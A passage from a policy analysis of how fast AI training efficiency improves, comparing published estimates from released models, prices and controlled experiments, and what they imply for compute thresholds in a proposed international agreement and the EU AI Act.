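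The list of approved techniques connects the research restrictions to the compute thresholds. Inspectors would check the code for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and refuse permission if it used a method not on the list. In effect, the coalition would try to keep g close to 1 for these runs, so that 10^24 FLOP continued to produce roughly the same capability. MIRI expects compute to be a better guide to capability under these conditions, which would make the threshold more accurate as well as longer-lasting.

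Nobody would check the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP, although the research ban would still apply to them. A secret project would need methods a hundred times as efficient as the approved ones to do with 10^22 FLOP what others could do with 10^24. At the pace of progress before the ban, developing those methods would take a little over four years if g is 3 and two years if g is 10. The ban should slow this down, since a secret project couldn't draw on published research or recruit openly. MIRI describes the thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with existing methods, and that 10^22 is too little even with illicit ones.

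The research restrictions would be harder to enforce if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors can interview a few thousand specialists, but not every copy of a model that can improve training algorithms. MIRI gives this as one reason to keep the threshold below the level of current frontier models. If illicit research still made much more efficient methods available, the coalition would have to lower its thresholds. Under the two-country version, the government responsible for that research could veto the cut.

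## How fast is algorithmic progress, judging by released models?

Estimates from released models put the annual efficiency factor, g, between about 3 and 60, and most have very wide margins of error. The lower estimates come mainly from older models and from prices, and the higher ones from recent models that matched an earlier model's test scores with much less training compute. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who had worked on two of the main estimates, guessed that g was about 10.

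Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much models have improved, estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. If researchers overestimate how much extra compute helped, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

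The data are also limited. For each model, researchers need a release date, a measure of capability and a figure for training compute, which developers often keep secret. Models reach top marks on many benchmarks within a year or two, leaving few that researchers can use to compare models over a long period.

### A statistical model of 231 language models

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It is now partly a historical estimate, because the data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models and kept about 231 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the score on one of three standard collections of text. The score measures how well a model predicts the next word and converts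 directly into a loss. Their main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and training data:

L = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, and P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Adding parameters or data reduces the loss, but by less each time.

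The next step brings in time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as extra parameters and extra data. A model published in year Y then performs like a larger model from a base year, Y0, with an effective size and an effective dataset of:

P_eff = P × e^(p × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(d × (Y − Y0))

Here p and d are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the equation that they fitted to the models:

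L = E + (A / P^a) × e^(−a × p × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^b) × e^(−b × d × (Y − Y0))

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, so the two rates add, and g = e^(p + d). If parameters and data each doubled in effectiveness every 16 months, the compute needed for a fixed loss would halve every eight months.

The team tried about 90 versions of this model. To compare them, they left out one language model at a time and checked how well each version predicted the omitted model's loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 6.1 months (90% confidence interval: 3.3 to 11.3). This corresponds to a g of 3.9, with an interval of 2.1 to 12. Pooling the results of different versions gives a halving time of 7.5 months, or a g of about 3, but the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, or a g between 1.4 and 130.

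Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues were sceptical of the fastest rates in these intervals and warned against extrapolating over many years. Their trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

Later publications give different intervals for what appears to be the same study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says efficiency has improved "roughly 2-6x per year", citing a study from 2024, presumably this one. Epoch AI lists the study's estimate as 3x per year, with an interval from 1.5x to 64x, because a recalculation with updated data widened the original interval. A government relying on the safety report would think the estimate was much more precise than it is.

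### Do better laboratories use less data?

In these equations, p and d depend only on the year, so the equations treat all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could badly distort the result. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories probably decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The dataset doesn't record the quality of these methods, so the fitted equation attributes some of the effect of better methods to the amount of data.

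Whitfill shows this with a simplified version of the model that considers only data. Let u be a laboratory's advantage over the average for that year. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − b × ln D − b × d × (Y − Y0) − b × u

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left out the last term, which biases the estimates if u is correlated with the size of the dataset. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to data, so the estimate of b is too high and the estimate of progress, d, is too low. If the best laboratories use less data, the estimate of b is too low and the estimate of d is too high.

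Companies with better algorithms could use either more data or less. A company that is good at preparing data may well have good algorithms too. But if Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat a rival like xAI with a modest dataset, it would have little reason to pay for a huge one. In a simulation based on the dates and dataset sizes in the original study, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much the simulation assumes laboratories differ, and Whitfill advises against taking their exact size too seriously.

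To estimate the real error, Whitfill compared two values of b. It was about 0.37 in experiments that held algorithms fixed and about 0.04 in the study of released models. Researchers calculate d by dividing the effect of time by b, so if the true value of b is 0.37, the study's estimate of progress would be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their dataset.

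The ninefold error is in the growth rate, so correcting it does not simply divide g by nine. If the same correction applied to parameters as well as data, a g of 3 would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13. The halving time would lengthen from 7.6 months to 5.7 years, and a threshold falling at this pace would take almost 38 years to drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

In the February article for Epoch AI, Ho accepted that the assumption of equal laboratories was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks g is probably several times a year, because different methods give similar results and comparisons of individual models support them. For example, the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on the MMLU exam implies a g of 2 to 5.

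The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's criticism applies to nearly every estimate from released models: developers chose how much compute each model used. The comparison with GPT-3 is more persuasive. At a g of 1.13, five years of progress would cut the compute needed by less than half, whereas even at the low end of Ho's range the cut would be about 97%. The full ninefold correction is therefore probably too large for recent models, though a smaller one could be right. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker later produced another statistical estimate, which Epoch AI lists as 3, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40.

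### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

There is a simpler method that needs no scaling law. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, used it in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Choose a capability level. Scher used scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached this score, with their release dates and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.
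3. Start with the earliest, and keep only those that used less compute than every model before them.
4. Plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against the release date, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives g for that score.
5. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

Scher applied this to models from 2023 to 2025, using every fifth score from 5 to 60. The median of the twelve slopes was 16-fold a year, or a halving time of about three months. The weighted mean was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounded to 60, or a halving time of about two months. Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, because the models that reached them had all come out within a few weeks of each other.

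The method measures catch-up progress, since it starts with the first model to reach a score and follows the models that later matched it. Some of the later models may have learned from the outputs of better ones. Scher thinks these models should count, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the same tests with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, an elevenfold reduction that is equivalent to about 47-fold a year. Both models came from one company, so differences between laboratories can't explain the gap. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as many tokens on the tests, so part of the reduction in training compute came from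 using more compute to answer.

### The dispute over Llama and Grok

A commenter on the forum where Scher posted the full analysis objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, a later model of ordinary efficiency looks like a major algorithmic advance. The commenter expected the method to give results close to earlier estimates if these two models were excluded.

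Scher replied that it did not. With both models removed, the median was still 16 and the weighted mean fell only from 57 to 44. Several of the steepest slopes were for scores at which neither model counted. The commenter withdrew the claim but pointed out that the drop in the mean was still large for what was really the loss of one model, Grok 3.

The weighted mean depends even more on one of the twelve scores. The slope for a score of 45 was almost 30,000 times a year, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score with much less compute about a week after Grok 3 became the first model to do so. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Without this score, the weighted mean would be about 25. The median of 16 is the better summary because it is less sensitive to such outliers.

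The commenter had other doubts that Scher's recalculation did not settle. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models may be less capable than their scores suggest. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Scher agreed that benchmark-focused training and leaked questions were important limitations but was less worried about the extra compute, because the compute needed for a dangerous task would usually be cheap. One study Scher cites put the cost of a successful cyberattack by a language model at about $24.

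By the end, Scher's and the commenter's estimates were close. Both thought 3 was too low for catch-up progress, and each made a forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth as much, but partly because the commenter thought such a test would overstate true progress. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

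### Both methods on the same data

Scher's figures are much higher than those from the 231 older models, but the two studies differ in period and test as well as method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied three methods to a single collection of models, mostly from 2023 onwards, and got estimates of 6, 10 and 20.

First they put the models on a common scale. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, at 2.65. They then related a model's capability, S, to its training compute, C:

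S = k × ln C + q

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and q is the quality of the model's algorithms and data.

For their main estimate, they found k by comparing models that shared the same algorithms and data but had different amounts of compute. Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168. They used this average to calculate q for the other models and found that q rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

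A small change in k has a large effect on this result. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a g of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a g of 20. With the uncertainty within each family included, estimates of g range from 1 to 50. The main analysis excluded the models that the team could identify as distilled, but adding them back only lowered the central estimate from 6 to 5.

The team also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, which lowered g to 2.7. They consider this too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

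For a second estimate, they drew lines through the models that used the least compute, much as Scher did. Ten overlapping bands of capability gave values from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. The two highest values, 300 and 400, came from neighbouring bands that probably share models. The two most capable bands both gave 2. The team warned that this method can produce absurd results over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute needs would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

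Their third estimate, from an ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date, was 20, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. Training compute grew over the same years that algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression.

Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the figure of 6 most and put the other two in an appendix. Scher disagrees because the 6 depends on a value of k from only twelve Llama models, whereas the line method uses more models and fewer assumptions. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the numbers alone don't strongly support either view. The choice also depends on the purpose. The main estimate tries to exclude distillation and follows the leading models, so it is closer to frontier progress, while Scher deliberately measures catch-up.

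*Rosetta Stone* also tested whether developers were training for the benchmarks. Models did better on benchmarks that leading companies publicise than on others, by 0.12 units on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that benchmark training explains most of the measured progress, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

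### What prices show

Prices offer evidence that doesn't rely on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark. They estimated that, among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

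Part of this fall in price comes from competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, the study looked at open-weight models. Any company can download these and sell access to them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. For these models, the price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4.7 on a mathematics test modelled on the AIME competition. Dividing these figures by about 1.4, to account for chips becoming 30% cheaper each year, leaves 3.2 for science and 3.3 for mathematics, which the study attributes to better algorithms.

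Including all open-weight models, rather than only those that improved on earlier ones, lowers the science figure to 0.85, which means no progress, and the mathematics figure to 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other qualities, such as speed. The rate also varies with the models' scores. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the group of models that did best on the science questions but only 1.7-fold for the weakest group.

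A more basic problem is that these prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, whereas a threshold applies to the compute needed to train it. Developers can use more training compute to lower running costs, by training a smaller model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting the running cost tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Prices could therefore fall quickly even if training became no more efficient, and the match with the older estimate of 3 may be a coincidence.

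### Combining the estimates

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, needed a single rate of efficiency progress to study whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or researchers. The October 2026 paper averages four estimates of the natural logarithm of g:

- 1.17 from *The Price of Progress*, with half the weight;
- 0.99 from the 2024 study of language models, with a sixth;
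- 0.92 from a study of image recognition, with a sixth;
- 0.09 from experiments that isolate the gains that don't depend on a model's scale, with a sixth.

The average is 0.92, which makes g about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This is a sensible approach to Tadepalli's question, which mainly concerns the cost of running models, but it would be a poor basis for a training threshold because half the weight goes to prices. The estimate of 0.09 also deliberately leaves out most of the progress that the experiments found. Without that estimate, g would be about 3. The average excludes Scher's estimates and those in *A Rosetta Stone*.

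The range is also too narrow. Tadepalli calculates it by averaging the uncertainty of the four estimates, which ignores how much they disagree. One of the estimates, 0.09, is far below the bottom of the range, which is 0.42. Tadepalli acknowledges that published rates differ by an order of magnitude and concludes that measuring efficiency better would do the most to settle the paper's main question.

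Ho estimated the figure of 10 for Epoch AI by judgment, without a formula, and gave an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The figure is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, which published estimates capture poorly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for it. Post-training appears to add a lot. A study by Ho and a colleague found that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

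The table gives the main estimates as rounded annual efficiency factors. The entries for language models and for Tadepalli are converted from published halving times and logarithms.

| Estimate | Period of data | Stage | Method | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, preferred version | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical model | 3.9 | 2.1–12 (90%) |
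| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, versions pooled | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 1.4–130 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Published 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher), median | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Line through cheapest models | 16 | 2–30,000 (range of slopes) |
| MIRI (Scher), weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Line through cheapest models | 57 | 2–30,000 (range of slopes) |
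| MIRI (Scher), overall view | Forecast for 2026 | Pre- and post-training | Judgment | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main | Mostly 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model, using Llama families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct | Mostly 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Line through cheapest models | 10 | 2–400 (range of slopes) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | Mostly 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
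| Gundlach and colleagues, science | 2024–2025 | Running the model | Prices, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 2024–2025 | Running the model | Prices, adjusted for hardware | 3.3 | 1.4–7.9 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | 2012–2025 | Mixed | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | As of February 2026 | All training | Judgment | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

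Policy writers sometimes reduce these estimates to a single range. Barnett, for example, gives 3 to 60, citing the 2024 study, Ho's article and Scher. But both ends of that range are central values, and the intervals around them extend well beyond 60 and below 3.

Ho's article still appears to give Epoch AI's latest overall estimate. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, includes later pieces on Chinese and open models, automated research and the scores of GPT-6 Astra, but none announces a new rate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an Epoch AI report that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. That report, like *The Price of Progress*, concerns the cost of using models.

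Ho finds even the central estimate, a tenfold efficiency gain each year, hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet their designs are fairly similar, and Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that work best in large training runs.

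## What do controlled experiments add, and does progress depend on scale?

Controlled experiments suggest that training methods alone have improved more slowly than released models imply, and that many of the gains are larger in bigger training runs. In such an experiment, researchers train an old design and a new one and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Because the researchers set the amount of compute, they avoid the bias that Whitfill found in data on released models, where each laboratory chose how much compute to use. But they can usually afford to train only small models. Even an experiment from September 2026 stopped at 10^19 FLOP per run, a millionth of the EU's threshold.

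Hernandez and Brown (2020) used an early form of this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained a series of image-recognition models and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7. A more demanding target gave almost the same rate, but the efficiency of translation models had risen 61-fold in three years.

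The result depended on some arbitrary details. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown still thought their figure was probably too low, because the method doesn't count the progress that first made a capability possible. This matters less for a threshold, which has to track the compute needed for a capability after somebody has reached it.

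### Old and new language models side by side

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from released models. They first published the study in November 2025 and have since revised it.

They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most swaps made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.17. Replacing four components at once reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, much less than the factor of about 3.5 that the separate results implied. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a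 modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains from individual research papers would therefore overestimate progress.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an earlier design that reads text one word at a time. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, the team fitted a curve to the lowest loss it reached at each level of compute:

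L = E + A / C^a

L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that always remains, and C is training compute. The exponent a, which determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

Epoch AI reports that, in the first version of the study, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In the revised version, the figure at 10^15 FLOP is 7.9. A transformer with the four older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed how well transformers scale.

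A better balance between model size and data also helps more in larger runs. Compute is roughly 6 × P × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters (P) and more training data (D). A 2020 guideline, known as Kaplan scaling, led developers to build models that were too large for the data they used. A team at DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the gain from this correction instead of training new models.

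Extending the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the largest training budgets of 2023, gave these gains:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with the transformer;
- 3.7-fold from rebalancing model size and data;
- 2.6-fold from improvements that they treated as equally useful at every scale.

Together these come to a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a g of 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the gain. For small models, the total was under 100-fold, even after the team added estimates from other research for improvements it had not tested, such as better data.

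The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or a g between 1.8 and 2.6. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, because it held throughout these tests.

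### Progress without new methods

If efficiency gains grow with scale, researchers can measure rapid progress even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a transformer is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 10^23. A company that scales up the same kind of transformer from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP will seem to have become ten times as efficient, measured against the LSTM. But training last year's transformer still takes as much compute as before, so there is no reason to lower a threshold meant to cover it.

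Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference can affect an index of progress. They considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all used a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Efficiency grew by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but did not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the team assumed that the design always halves the compute needed. An index would therefore give a g of either 1.63 or 1 for the same models.

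*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses the first version of the study to separate these effects. It puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling times are about 7 and 13 months, or g values of 3.3 and 1.9. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a developer who already used them would have seen much slower progress.

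On this basis, Forethought argues that a permanent limit on training compute would stay effective longer than its supporters expect. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, because efficiency triples every year, would also restrict research. If much of that gain required ever larger runs, progress under the limit would be slower and there would be less need to restrict research. The argument is plausible, but the figure of 1.9 is only a rough guide, since 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of MIRI's limit and the experiments did not cover post-training.

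### Do large advances show up in small tests?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago examined whether researchers could recognise important advances in small experiments. They called an advance compute-dependent if its main benefits appear in large runs and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and the mixture of experts by a factor of 7 to 11. They classed both as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and a better way of encoding word order, which they classed as compute-independent, each reduced it by a factor of about 1.7.

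The group then added several techniques to small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value below 1 in the table means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Group's classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
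| Three techniques combined | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent techniques hurt performance in the smaller model but barely did so in the larger one. This fits the group's prediction, but neither technique produced a gain at either size, so the experiment does not show that they become valuable in large runs. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent techniques nearly halved in the larger model, which suggests that they also depend on scale, but become less useful as it increases. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether either trend continues. The experiments also did not test mixture of experts or compare the transformer with an older design.

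Josephson, a member of the group, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also describes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips. If so, large companies can identify compute-dependent advances without a full-sized run, but a university or regulator with a handful of chips may be unable to.

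Researchers also disagree about which advances depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The 88% share attributed to scale-dependent changes could therefore be too low.

### How much comes from better data?

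Better training data raises a model's score without adding any operations, so estimates from released models count it as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of the training recipe. They took one openly published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different pairings of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

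Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it 3.7-fold. Making both changes gave a g of 1.57, or about a 15-fold gain over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they seem to overlap, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

They give several reasons why their g is lower than the usual estimate of 3. Their models may have been too small to benefit from some inventions, and they did not study synthetic data (text that other models write) or data from human experts. Data could also matter less at larger scales. A small model benefits from carefully selected text because it can't absorb much, whereas a large one can learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same material many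 times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute.

Part of the gain from data may also come from training on material that more closely resembles the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Alibaba's Qwen3, which trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with Meta's Llama 2, which trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that. Whether such progress should lower a threshold depends on which capability the law is meant to address. For example, better programming data could make a model more useful for cyberattacks without making it any better at biology.

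### When a larger model does part of the work

Synthetic data and distillation can make a small model seem more efficient than it is, because some of the compute behind its performance was used by another model. Epoch AI divides the compute used in distillation into three parts: training the larger "teacher" model, running it to produce material for the smaller "student", and training the student. Policies usually count only the last part.

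DistilBERT, from 2019, is an old but simple example. It kept nearly all the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Adding the compute used to train the teacher brings the total to at least 103 units, slightly more than training BERT alone. If ten students shared one teacher, each would account for at least 13 units, and the gain would be less than eightfold.

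Whether an index should include the teacher depends on what the law is meant to control. If a suitable teacher is already available to anyone, the next developer needs only 3 units, and a threshold meant to cover the same capability has to reflect that. The 33-fold figure would be misleading for a law meant to stop anyone from reaching a new capability, because somebody would first have to train a teacher with that capability.

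The index and the law also need to count compute in the same way. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates of training compute. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. If developers came to rely more on synthetic data, an index based on Epoch AI's estimates could fall faster than the compute that the AI Act counts.

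### What the headline rates count

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that three well-known estimates measure different things and agree largely by coincidence. The first is the halving time of about eight months from the study of 231 language models. The second is a guess of fourfold progress a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is the threefold annual gain in *The Price of Progress*.

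On this view, the estimate from language models mainly reflects the growing advantage of transformers in larger runs. The estimate from prices concerns the cost of running models, which falls because companies distil ever better large models into small ones. Amodei's guess may count some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and they run at only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%, until engineers bring them back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider would see only more compute used at the same 60%. A compute threshold counts the operations that chips perform, so an index for lowering it should exclude such gains.

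Byrnes estimates that core training methods, excluding the transformer and the correction to Kaplan scaling, have improved in efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018. That is about 30% a year, or a g of only 1.3. Better data would add to this, but Byrnes gives no general figure for it. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, first estimated a three- to fivefold gain and raised the figure to tenfold after readers pointed out newer techniques.

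One reader objected that the study of language models included many models from after 2018, trained at different times and with different amounts of compute. The reader argued that if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the statistical model should have shown no progress. The objection is reasonable, but the same reader noted that compute and release date rise together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. The data also go back to 2012, so they combine older designs with transformers. In addition, the fitted equation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

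Another reader argued that Byrnes should count reinforcement learning and other post-training methods as efficiency gains, because they let a small model match a larger one. The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The 30% a year figure is therefore too low for a law that counts all training compute, even if it is right for the methods Byrnes set out to measure.

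### Different thresholds may need different cuts

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each training method has its own rising line. If a new method helps equally at every scale, its line is parallel to the old one and to its left, so every threshold should be lowered by the same factor. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute increases, so higher thresholds should be lowered by a larger factor.

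The correction to Kaplan scaling is a useful example because Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for its effect. It implies the following gains at three possible threshold levels:

| Compute with Kaplan scaling | Gain from rebalancing | Compute for the same loss with Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 130 | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |

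If a regulator measured this change at 10^26 FLOP and applied the result to every threshold, it would set the threshold that began at 10^22 FLOP about 40 times too low. Nobody would have kept using Kaplan scaling in runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the largest gain is hypothetical. Still, an index that suits one of the thresholds in MIRI's draft, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, might not suit the other, or a law that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

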